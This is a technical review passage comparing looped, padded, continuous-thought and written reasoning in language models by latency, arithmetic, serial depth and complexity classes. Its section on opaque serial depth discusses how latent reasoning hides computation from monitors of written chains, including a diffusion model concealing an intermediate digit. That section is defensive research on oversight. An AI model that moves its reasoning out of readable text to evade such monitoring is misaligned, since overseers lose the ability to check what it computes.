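FLOPs predict waiting time much less well when models of different sizes decode for a few users. Sukthanker and Cameron report that an unlooped model of 4 billion parameters takes only 1.4 times as long per token as their looped model of 0.8 billion, although it does roughly four times the arithmetic. Memory traffic also differs about fourfold, so it doesn't explain the small gap either. The two models run nearly the same number of layers per token, 32 and 30, which suggests that much of the time goes to fixed overhead in each layer. The larger model also scored 83%, compared with 48% for the looped one.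 nostalgebraist had proposed a larger ordinary model as the alternative, and here it was clearly the better choice for someone with enough memory.

*What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such fixed delays in Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters that runs its 24 layers four times. On an Nvidia GH200, generating one token for one user took 13.05 milliseconds of processor time and required 5,689 kernels, which are small separate programs on the chip. At the memory speed that Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives for the related H100, reading the parameters four times would take about 3.4 milliseconds. Most of the kernels did little arithmetic but still ran for a few microseconds each.

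When Lu and colleagues merged many of these kernels, Ouro ran 1.11 to 1.59 times as fast and gave identical output on all 1,014 requests they compared. They also improved the software for Huginn, Geiping and colleagues' model. The original program reserved 256 cache slots per token but never used 124 of them, which limited how many requests it could serve at once. With all their changes, Huginn ran 1.77 to 3.16 times as fast. If a published comparison finds a looped model faster or slower by a factor of less than about three, the difference may therefore reflect the software as much as the method.

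Ordinary models have a similar problem on fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user, the memory account overestimates the speedup from faster hardware by a factor of three. So the times in our table are lower limits, and the actual gaps between methods could be larger or smaller.

### Xu and Sato's defence of comparing steps with loops

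Theoretical papers often compare the number of written steps with the number of loops, even though a loop over a long sequence takes far more arithmetic than one written token. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, acknowledge that this may look unfair but argue that the two have comparable latency. With a KV cache, a written step takes little arithmetic but spends its time reading memory, which leaves the arithmetic units underused. Their looped model recomputes every position on each loop, which takes more arithmetic but uses the hardware better.

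Our example supports them for a short question and a single user. One loop of the whole 3-billion-parameter model over 100 positions takes 7.3 milliseconds, the same as one written token, because each requires reading the parameters once. The same applies to a model running on a phone or a robot, where the chip has no other requests to process at the same time.

The defence weakens once the number of requests times the sequence length exceeds the threshold of about 240 positions. With 32 requests of 100 tokens each, a loop takes 97 milliseconds, while a written step for all 32 still takes 7.3 milliseconds. Even for a single user, a loop over 1,000 tokens takes about four times as long as a written step. This matters especially for Xu and Sato's results, which concern inputs that grow without limit, because a long enough input makes the loop compute-bound on any fixed chip.

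Xu and Sato's constructions also give the two models different sizes. To evaluate a graph of calculations, their latent model may need more parameters as the graph grows, whereas the bound for the written-reasoning model does not depend on the graph's size. Each loop may then require reading more parameters and doing more arithmetic than writing a token does. The looped model can still answer first if it needs far fewer iterations, and they prove that it needs far fewer for some problems. In the example with 32 requests and models of equal size, each loop would have to replace more than 13 written tokens to answer first.

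## Serial depth: how many operations must wait for one another

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It stays the same when the chip, the software or the number of users changes, even though these affect how long an answer takes. On an ideal machine, with unlimited processors and no delays for reading memory, serial depth alone would determine how long a computation takes, because all other operations could run in parallel with the longest chain.

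### Depth in layers

The simplest unit of depth is the layer. A model with L layers that answers directly has a depth of L, however long the question is, because each layer processes all positions in parallel. Each token the model writes before its answer needs another pass, which adds L. Writing T tokens therefore gives a depth of (T + 1)·L, counting the pass over the question, or about T·L for a long chain. Likewise, m continuous thoughts give a depth of (m + 1)·L, or about m·L when m is large.

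A looped model that runs L_once layers once and L_rec layers R times has depth L_once + R·L_rec, which equals R·L when the loop covers all L layers. Adding any number of pause tokens leaves the depth at L.

Suppose the invented 3-billion-parameter model has 24 layers, and its looped version runs eight of them once and the other 16 four times.

| Method | Depth up to the first answer token | Depth in the example (layers) | FLOPs added (billions) |
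|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | L | 24 | 0 |
| Pause tokens (24) | L | 24 | 144 |
| Looped model (4 loops) | L_once + R·L_rec | 72 | 1,320 |
| Continuous thoughts (6) | (m + 1)·L | 168 | 36 |
| Explicit chain-of-thought (24) | (T + 1)·L | 600 | 144 |

The six continuous thoughts give more than twice the depth of the looped model with about 1/37 of the extra arithmetic. With the same amount of arithmetic, the written chain is 25 times as deep as the model with pauses. The methods can also be combined, and if the looped model wrote 24 tokens, its depth would be 1,800 layers. LOTUS, which refines 150 latent positions together in seven passes, has a depth of about 7L, the same as the six continuous thoughts.

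Pauses add no sequential computation because they are part of the input, as Goyal and colleagues explain in an appendix. Extra attention heads don't add any either, but extra layers add sequential operations and increase the time in proportion. Goyal and colleagues estimate that a written chain of M tokens takes roughly M·L operations in sequence, where L is the number of layers. This is M times the depth of a model with pauses.

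Pauses add width instead of depth, because they give each layer more vectors to work with. Goyal and colleagues prove that, for some tasks made up of many independent calculations, a two-layer transformer can succeed only if it has pauses. Their experimental results roughly fit this account. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, their one-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36% to 56% on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied text. On GSM8K, where the steps build on one another, its score rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. This is weak evidence, because a model that solves so few GSM8K problems may lack much more than depth. Also, their 130-million-parameter model gained nothing on SQuAD.

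### From layers to circuits

Layers are a good enough unit for comparing methods that run on the same model, but it's unclear how to count them across architectures. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step is a layer of its own, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple linear one. They avoid the problem by using circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory.

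A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, with no cycles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One applies an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, to two numbers. The other applies a piecewise analytic function, such as an exponential or any of the usual activation functions, to one number. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

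Because a gate takes at most two numbers, a sum of more than two numbers needs several levels of gates. The first level adds the numbers in pairs, the next adds those results in pairs, and so on. A sum over n inputs therefore has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, arranged in ten levels.

The serial depth of a network that computes a function f is then

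Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the longest path in C).

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table could replace any network, and its depth would grow only with the size of the input. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound, and the published figures are all such bounds.

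Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1), adds them up (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
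- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total of 9 is only an upper bound. This network computes a piecewise linear function of a single number, and the definition, taken literally, allows such a function as one gate, so the network's minimum depth is 1. Real language models have far too many inputs for this shortcut, but nobody knows how far their bounds are above the minimum.

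For Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers, the same accounting gives a depth of 169 for each of the 22 layers whose attention covers only 512 tokens. The other four attend to the whole context of S tokens, and each has a depth of 151 + 2·log₂ S. With the embedding and output steps, the total is

4,370 + 8·log₂ S,

or 4,490 at the maximum context of 32,768 tokens. Doubling the context adds only 8. The bound for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, is 11,662.

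These numbers also depend on the method of calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote software that derives a bound from a model's code, and it gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, 28% more than their calculation by hand. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, get 1,954 for the same model. They let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several, and they limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. They recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

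For an ordinary transformer with hidden vectors of d numbers, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L·(4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with d = 4,096 and a context of 4,096 tokens has a depth of about 77 per layer. Because the logarithms change slowly, the number of layers remains a good guide to the depth of ordinary transformers.

For other architectures, even the number of steps that software runs in sequence can overstate serial depth. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, can process tokens in parallel with only a logarithmic increase in depth as the text gets longer, although software usually runs the equivalent calculation one token at a time. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, while they count continuous thoughts and loops at full depth.

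### Total depth and opaque depth

In the same model, 100 written tokens and 100 continuous thoughts have nearly the same total serial depth. But a person can read the written chain after every pass, and may be unable to read anything in the continuous chain until the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this difference with opaque serial depth, the greatest serial depth between two points that a person can read. To calculate it, they mark some nodes in the circuit as interpretable, always including the question and the answer, and find the deepest computation between marked nodes.

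If Gemma 3 1B ran 100 steps of written or continuous reasoning, at a depth of 4,490 per pass, the bound on total depth would be about 450,000. The written chain's opaque depth would still be 4,490, because every token is readable. If nobody can read the continuous thoughts, their opaque depth is about 450,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed the measure for AI safety. If a model must write down part of a long calculation to complete it, someone who monitors the text has a chance to notice what it is doing.

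They also calculate how opaque depth grows in different architectures. In the table, O(…) gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of any length | O(L·(log S + log d)) |
| Recurrent network that passes a hidden state from token to token | O((L + S)·log d) |
| Transformer with m unreadable continuous thoughts | O(m·L·(log S + log d)) |
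| Text diffusion with readable text after every step | the depth of one step |
| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between requests | no bound in terms of L, S and d |

In a recurrent network, a path can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but not back down, so serial depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. A continuous thought feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. Each thought therefore adds a full pass through the layers, and serial depth grows with the number of layers times the number of thoughts.

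A looped model that writes its reasoning has the opaque depth of one looped pass, at most R times that of an ordinary pass. Geiping and colleagues propose sharing the cache across loops to save memory, which changes this depth. The first loop at a new position can then use what the last loop produced at an earlier one, which it can't do when each loop has its own cache. A chain of operations can therefore run through all the loops at one token and continue from the first loop at the next, without passing through the written text. Sheffield and colleagues, citing MBaert's LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), conclude that opaque depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

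Researchers comparing accuracy should match models on total depth. Matching a latent model to a written chain on opaque depth would leave the latent model only one pass and no latent thoughts. Opaque depth is better reported alongside accuracy, as a drawback of reasoning in a form that people can't read.

### Disputes over what is readable

Opaque depth depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of "readable". They suggest checking whether someone who sees only a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. They also suggest checking whether training pushed the model to imitate human text at that point. If it did, and other incentives were weak, the content is probably understandable.

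Some latent vectors are hard to classify as readable or opaque because software can translate them into words. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's output head to a hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether this makes continuous thoughts readable, and assume for their calculation that it doesn't. They are more willing to count a vector as readable if it mixes the embeddings of several likely tokens and the model can use it without further training. Sheffield and colleagues count such mixtures as unreadable because the model never encountered them in pretraining. Ten mixtures in a row therefore have an opaque depth of one pass if mixtures are readable and eleven if they aren't. The latent tokens in Latent-SFT are also mixtures of embeddings, but the model was trained to compress several written tokens into each one, so the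 argument for counting mixtures as readable doesn't clearly apply to them.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured how much the bound on a text diffusion model's opaque depth depends on whether its intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises them all together, in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes token embeddings according to their probabilities. The bound is 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound of 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on.

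The higher figure assumes all 48 steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the ratio to between seven and ten. Both models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The software also inflates the bounds by counting the work of sorting tokens by subnetwork, although the models later reverse the sorting. This probably explains why the bound for this 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model is higher than the 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter version.

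Engels and colleagues tested whether the intermediate vectors are readable by keeping only the information about tokens with a probability of at least 3%. DiffusionGemma still did as well on benchmarks. On 800 user prompts, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, even in the earliest steps. The vectors therefore seem to hold mostly guesses about the final text, which supports the ratio of 1.1.

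But that ratio applies only to someone who reads every intermediate step. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it, so the 3 didn't appear in the final text. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavy training on task success could make future models' vectors harder to read.

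Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on such tests. They define readability by origin in natural language, which they interpret broadly enough to include code and images. A point counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there.
- The output still consists only of tokens that had a meaning in pretraining.
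- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training doesn't send gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through that point from later steps.

Coconut's thoughts add to opaque depth because they are continuous vectors and training sends gradients through them, so 1,000 thoughts would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of one pass. DiffusionGemma also has a high opaque depth, regardless of what tests on its vectors find, while diffusion models that pass only ordinary tokens from one step to the next have a low one. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that techniques for reading vectors can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

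Under this rule, a company can calculate a model's opaque depth from its architecture and training plan before training it. The drawback is that the calculation doesn't account for how the model actually writes, so tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, turns the written chain into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they aim to detect changes of architecture, and they recommend measuring legibility separately.

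### Available depth and used depth

The argument for matching depth is that some calculations have steps that each need the previous result, and extra width can't replace those steps. Six pauses use as much arithmetic as six continuous thoughts but give only a seventh of the depth, so the thoughts may perform better only because they allow more sequential steps. A model that loops all its layers seven times would match the depth of the thoughts, but with the 110 positions in our example, its extra loops would add 660 position-passes, compared with six for the thoughts. No single baseline of this kind can match both arithmetic and depth, so each comparison leaves a different explanation open.

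The main objection is that a model may not use the depth it has. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme example. Each of its 61 layers contains two repeated normalisation procedures with a depth of about 100 each, for a total of about 12,200. Each procedure takes only 16 numbers as input and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting figure a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

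Loops and written tokens can also add depth without adding useful steps. Another LessWrong post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, argues that processing the same token again presumably stops helping after some number of loops. In a written chain of thought, a word such as "the" adds as much depth as the result of a calculation.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also suggest that depth poorly predicts how many steps a model can carry out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which models had to follow a series of arithmetic assignments with written reasoning switched off. The problems Astra solved half the time were about seven times as long as those GPT-4 solved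 at the same rate, and four times as long as those of the next best OpenAI model. If Pachocki's statement covers all the relevant depth, GPT-4 may have left much of its depth unused, or Astra may fit more of the calculation into each layer. The statement may also leave out depth that comes from a shared cache, since MBaert designed the task to suit a model with one. The test alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

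Sheffield and colleagues respond to the general objection by saying that available depth is only a proxy, but has practical advantages. The alternative is to measure what a model can do without readable steps, but the result depends on how researchers prompt or train the model. Too little training may miss abilities the model has, while too much may teach it new ones. Researchers also can't measure this before the model exists. Sheffield and colleagues also suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the arithmetic done along it, so that a long series of trivial operations would count for little.

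Available depth is an upper limit on the depth a model uses, and that is enough for comparing reasoning methods. If two models have the same limit, a longer available chain of operations can't explain why one performs better, even if neither model uses all of it. If the model with more available depth performs better, depth remains a possible explanation until experiments that remove or alter individual steps show whether the model needed them. Unused depth still makes the user wait longer, because every pass and loop the model runs takes time.

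## What is proved when written steps and latent steps are equated

Several theoretical papers study which problems a model can solve with limited serial depth. They usually give each method the same number of steps, where a step is one written token, one continuous thought or one loop. Their theorems concern what a model with suitable weights could compute, whether or not training would find those weights, and establish little about how much arithmetic each method performs.

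### Calculations as graphs

Xu and Sato represent a calculation as a graph whose nodes are the inputs and the operations, with an arrow from each result to every operation that uses it. The size of the graph is the number of operations, which measures the total work. (Xu and Sato also count the inputs, but we leave them out because the model doesn't have to compute them.) The depth, as in a circuit, is the number of operations on the longest path.

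They prove that a model can evaluate any such graph by writing a number of tokens proportional to the graph's size. The model performs one operation at a time, each after the operations it depends on. At every step, attention looks up the earlier results that the next operation needs, the feedforward layers apply the operation, and the model writes the result as a token.

A looped model or a chain of continuous thoughts can evaluate the same graph in a number of iterations proportional to its depth. In this construction, the hidden vector has a slot for each node's value and a flag that marks whether that value is ready. Each iteration computes all the operations whose inputs are ready.

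These theorems show how many steps are enough, but either method might need fewer because one pass through a real transformer can often do several operations.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model has to multiply eight numbers, two at a time. It can multiply them in four pairs, then multiply the four results in two pairs, and finally multiply the last two results. This tree has seven operations and a depth of three, so the written chain needs seven steps and latent reasoning needs three. If each method did every operation only once, latent reasoning would take fewer steps but do the same total work.

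Now suppose that the model repeatedly squares its running result and adds the next number until it has used all eight. This also takes seven operations, but each one needs the previous result, so the depth is seven too and both methods need seven steps. A looped model gains nothing here from working in parallel, and it wastes arithmetic because it processes all eight positions on every loop to complete one operation.

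In the constructions in Xu and Sato's proof, latent reasoning does more total work than chain-of-thought, even for the tree. Each iteration recomputes every operation in the graph, and the flags cancel the results that aren't ready. The looped version also keeps a full copy of the calculation at every input position. The table gives the number of operations in each construction, excluding the steps that set up the calculation and read out the answer.

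| | Tree | Sequential chain |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the graph | 7 | 7 |
| Depth of the graph | 3 | 7 |
| Written tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Latent iterations | 3 | 7 |
| Operations computed by the written chain | 7 | 7 |
| Operations computed by continuous thoughts | 21 | 49 |
| Operations computed by the looped model | 168 | 392 |

A looped model could avoid much of this repetition by spreading the calculation over its positions, which would also allow narrower hidden vectors. Xu and Sato mention this option, but they chose the simpler construction because it isolates what looping contributes.

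In this construction, the latent model's size can grow with the graph because the model needs a separate copy of the parameters for each node. The written-reasoning model can use the same parameters for every multiplication, because it does only one at a time. The bound on the latent model's parameters is therefore the number for one operation times the size of the graph. For a graph with 1,000 operations, a latent model that takes the same number of steps as a written-reasoning model could be about 1,000 times as large.

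This comparison slightly favors the written chain because the parameter bound leaves out the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. The proof uses these embeddings to store which operation comes next and where to find its inputs, so they need an entry for every node. The model uses only one entry per step, though, so the longer table adds storage but hardly any arithmetic.

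### What a limited number of steps can compute

Xu and Sato compare the methods on inputs of any length n using a family of problem classes called TCᵏ. A problem belongs to TCᵏ if it can be solved by circuits whose gates can each take any number of yes-or-no inputs and output whether most of them are "yes". In these circuits, the number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and the depth only as fast as (log n)ᵏ.

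We can think of the gates as processors working in parallel and the depth as the time they take. For a problem in TC⁰, the time doesn't grow with the input. For TC¹ it can grow in proportion to log₂ n, and for TC² in proportion to (log₂ n)². With 1,024 inputs, those quantities are 10 and 100. An ordinary transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers, and earlier work showed that it can solve only problems in TC⁰.

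Xu and Sato prove that a model with (log n)ᵏ latent iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written tokens, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, some problems can be solved with (log n)ᵏ latent steps but not with as many written ones. Complexity theorists commonly assume that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Why written chains stay one class lower

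*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025), an earlier paper on the same question, gives a short argument for the limit on written chains. Suppose n is 1,024 and the vocabulary has only two tokens. In log₂ n = 10 steps, the model can write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check every token in every chain at once, testing whether the model would have written it after the tokens before it. Each check takes one pass through the fixed-depth transformer. Exactly one chain passes all its checks, so the circuit finds the outcome of the ten steps without working through them in sequence.

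A longer chain of (log n)² = 100 steps splits into ten blocks of ten. The circuit can compute each block without going through its steps one by one, but it still has to take the blocks in order. Its depth therefore grows with log n instead of (log n)², which puts the problem in TC¹ instead of TC².

The shortcut doesn't work for latent reasoning, because a hidden vector can take too many values for a circuit to try them all. Both methods make the same number of sequential passes, so the separation comes from how little information a token carries.

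The shortcut is useless for a real model. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible chains of ten tokens, more than any machine could check. The proof still holds because it requires only that this number grow no faster than a fixed power of n. In practice, ten written tokens do give a model ten more passes of serial computation.

The theorem equates the number of steps only up to a constant factor, so a chain of 100 log n tokens counts the same as one of log n tokens. Both models may have hidden vectors whose width grows as any fixed power of n, and each input length may have its own model. The written chain therefore falls short even with extra width, which makes this result stronger than the one about graphs. But widths of n and n³ also count the same, so the theorem doesn't equate parameters or arithmetic. The earlier paper lists a comparison of FLOPs as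 future work, while the later one justifies matching steps by latency.

The separation also shows only that some problem can be solved with (log n)² loops but not with as many written tokens, without identifying the problem. In the earlier paper, Xu and Sato name three that they say fit this description: solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether the members of two groups can all be paired off, and checking whether a string fits a given grammar. Their theorems show that (log n)² loops can solve these three problems, but not that as many written tokens can't.

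### Loops that reproduce a written chain

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) prove a related result, that a looped model can reproduce any number T of written reasoning steps in T loops. They describe written reasoning as a kind of looped model that produces only one new token per iteration, whereas a looped model updates every position. Looping is therefore at least as powerful for the same number of steps. According to Xu and Sato, this applies only if the written chain chooses its tokens deterministically.

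Saunshi and colleagues also show that loops can sometimes finish much sooner than a step-by-step calculation. One example is composing n elements of a group, such as finding the combined effect of n shuffles of a deck of cards. Going through the shuffles in order takes about n sequential operations. A one-layer transformer can do this in about log n loops because, as with the eight numbers, it can combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel.

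The simulation result equates the number of steps, but the amount of arithmetic can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes 24 tokens after a 100-token question. With a KV cache, it needs 124 position-passes. A looped model of the same size that needs all 124 positions on each of 24 loops would use 2,976, or 24 times as many. The proof shows that loops can do what the chain does, but a user with limited compute might still be better off with the chain.

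### Padding and looping with a fixed number of parameters

Merrill and Sabharwal hold the number of parameters fixed as the input grows. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, when padded with blank tokens, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The number of padding tokens may again grow as any fixed power of n.

Earlier work had shown that padding can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but not whether padding lets it compute everything in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal translate a problem into a logical formula whose variables each stand for a position in the input. With k variables, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions in an input of n tokens, and the model uses one padding token for each. Attention compares the results across these assignments, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. For an input of 100 tokens, a formula with three variables would need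 a million padding tokens. The model would then process 10,000 times as many positions as for the input alone, with the same parameters and number of serial layers.

With padding and (log n)ᵏ loops, the model can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the same class that Xu and Sato find for latent reasoning. About log n loops are enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do under standard assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal get the extra width by adding positions, while Xu and Sato widen the hidden vectors, which takes more parameters. Both methods increase the amount of arithmetic.

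Merrill and Sabharwal nevertheless conclude that looping and padding are "not as powerful as CoT". This is compatible with Xu and Sato's result because the two papers compare different numbers of steps. Xu and Sato give both methods (log n)ᵏ steps and find latent reasoning more powerful. Merrill and Sabharwal limit only the loops to (log n)ᵏ, to keep the calculation highly parallel, and let the written chain grow as a power of n. For n = 1,024, that could mean 100 loops against a million written tokens. With so many tokens, a model can carry out long sequential calculations that nobody knows how to do in parallel.

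### Counting by random sampling

Xu and Sato also prove a result in favour of written reasoning, about estimating how many solutions a problem has. For example, a formula might list several sets of conditions and be true whenever at least one set holds. Counting exactly how many assignments of its variables make it true is generally intractable, but an efficient algorithm can estimate the number by testing random samples, with the error and the chance of failure as small as desired.

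A model that writes out its reasoning can run a randomized algorithm for estimating a count, because it can use a sampled token as a coin toss and read the result back later. In the latent models Xu and Sato study, every step is deterministic until the model samples its answer. A latent model that could match the randomized algorithm would therefore amount to an efficient deterministic method for estimating the count. If no such method exists for some of these problems, written reasoning can solve problems that latent reasoning can't.

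The result extends from counting solutions to sampling them uniformly at random. When a model builds a solution one part at a time, the right probability for each choice depends on how many complete solutions that choice allows. Sampling well is therefore about as hard as estimating those counts.

This separation depends on randomness, not on the amount of computation. Both methods may take any number of steps polynomial in the input length. Extra iterations within that limit don't help the latent model, but access to random numbers might. Geiping and colleagues' looped model starts from a random state, so the proof doesn't cover it, though a trained model might not use that randomness.

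The assumption behind the counting result is more doubtful than the one behind TCᵏ. Xu and Sato call it standard, but many complexity theorists suspect that efficient algorithms never need randomness. If so, the deterministic methods would exist and the separation would disappear. The result also requires a single model for all input lengths, whereas the TCᵏ result allows a new one for each length. If the counting result allowed this too, a designer could build a set of random choices known to work into each latent model, which would remove its disadvantage.

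Using randomness can also take a lot of computation. In the earlier paper, Xu and Sato consider a model whose sampled chains lead to a good prediction with probability only slightly above one half. Sampling many chains and taking the median of their predictions makes the result reliable. If V is the number of possible answer tokens, δ the permitted chance of failure and γ the margin above one half, the proof asks for

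(2/γ²) × ln(V/δ)

chains for each answer token. With two possible tokens, a 1% chance of failure and chains that succeed 60% of the time, this comes to about 1,060 chains.

### What the theorems leave open about trained models

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. According to them, looped models and continuous thoughts are also equally powerful for the problems in TCᵏ. In experiments, Xu and Sato found looped models easier to train than Coconut, so they compared only looped models with written reasoning. Most of the looped models still had to be trained on small problems first and then on progressively larger ones.

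The results fit the theory in terms of steps. On sequences of 64 group elements, the looped model solved every problem with six loops, which is log₂ 64, and almost none with four. The written-reasoning model solved every problem with 32 tokens and almost none with 16, so it needed between 17 and 32. But the looped model did more arithmetic. Both models used the same two-layer block. Six loops over 64 positions take 384 position-passes through it, while 64 inputs and 32 written tokens take 96. By this rough count, the looped model needed about a fifth as many sequential steps and four times as much arithmetic.

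On another task, evaluating arithmetic expressions, the looped model reached 99.4% with four loops and the written-reasoning model reached 82.5% with 64 tokens. The written procedure for this task grows with the square of the expression's length, so the model had to skip much of it to fit within 64 tokens. A longer chain might have closed the gap.

The random-sampling experiment is a weaker test of the theory. The models had to colour three-point graphs with five colours so that every valid colouring was equally likely. The written-reasoning model came closer to this than the looped model, which favoured a small subset of the colourings. But a three-point graph has at most 125 colourings, and a looped model could easily represent the correct probabilities, so its failure probably reflects training. The written-reasoning model also learned from a record of each random proposal and whether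 the algorithm accepted it, while the looped model saw only the final colourings.

Coconut shows how much training can matter when the architecture stays the same. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, cite results from Hao and colleagues for versions trained with and without the gradual replacement of written steps. Accuracy was 34.1% on GSM8K and 99.8% on ProntoQA with gradual replacement, but 14.4% and 52.4% without it. Both versions have the same layers and the same number of thoughts, so a theorem about what the architecture can express applies equally to both.

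Zou and colleagues also argue that latent reasoning suffers from small errors that the theorems leave out. Xu and Sato do allow for rounding, but they choose weights that keep the values of different nodes clearly apart, which training may not do. When a model picks a token, it discards any error too small to change its choice. A continuous thought passes the error on. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor g and adds fresh noise. After m thoughts, the expected squared error is

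(1 − g²ᵐ) / (1 − g²)

times the error from a single step. With g = 1.1, this is about 10 after six thoughts and 457 after 24. With g = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3, so the seriousness of the problem depends on whether a trained model magnifies its errors or dampens them.

Zou and colleagues use this to explain why Coconut does worse than written reasoning on GSM8K, where a slightly wrong number can spoil the answer. The explanation is plausible, but their proof that written chains are safe covers only errors that leave every token unchanged, which makes the result true almost by definition. If an error makes the model write a wrong number, later steps will use that number as if it were correct.

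## One published comparison recalculated under each measure

A model that loops over a block of latent positions can't match a written chain in number of positions, number of sequential passes and amount of arithmetic all at once. Any published comparison of the two therefore favours one side on at least one measure, and recalculating the comparison under each measure shows how much the result depends on the measure chosen.

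### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a written chain has T tokens and a latent model refines P positions together in R passes.

| Quantity | Written chain | Looped latent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Positions added | T | P |
| Sequential passes | T | R |
| Position-passes | T | P × R |

To match a written chain of T tokens in both positions and passes, the latent model needs P = T and R = T. It then uses T² position-passes, T times as many as the written chain. For a 24-token chain, that is 576 position-passes compared with 24.

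Equal arithmetic requires P × R = T instead, where T is 24. If P = T, there is only one pass, and the latent positions become pause tokens. If R = T, there is only one position, and the model revises a single vector 24 times. Settings in between, such as six positions and four passes, match the arithmetic but have fewer than 24 positions and fewer than 24 passes.

The conflict arises because a model writing a chain of thought runs each position through its layers once, while a looped model runs all its latent positions through them on every pass. Continuous thoughts avoid this conflict because each pass adds one new position without recomputing the earlier ones. T thoughts so match T written tokens on all three quantities, but they take about as long, which removes the usual reason for using latent reasoning.

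Existing continuous-thought models also gain little from extra thoughts. When Ouali and colleagues ran CODI with twelve thoughts instead of the six it was trained with, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by about a point. A version trained with 24 thoughts might do better, but this result gives no reason to expect it to match written reasoning.

### The LOTUS experiment

LOTUS, the looped padded model, is a useful case because Fan and colleagues measured both accuracy and time and also trained narrower versions. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of 385,000 grade-school problems whose solutions contain only equations. LOTUS had six blocks of 25 latent positions and made six loops. It averaged 70.0% on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions over three training runs. A model that writes out its reasoning scored 71.5%, CODI with six thoughts scored 60.8%, and a model that answers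 directly scored 38.3%.

On one Nvidia H100 processing one question at a time, the reasoning took 133 milliseconds for LOTUS, 338.8 for the written chain of thought and 88.2 for CODI.

Another comparison between LOTUS and written reasoning used solutions that explain each step in a full sentence. LOTUS, with its width doubled to 300 positions, scored 68.13% and took 140.8 milliseconds, while written reasoning scored 68.41% and took 963.6 milliseconds.

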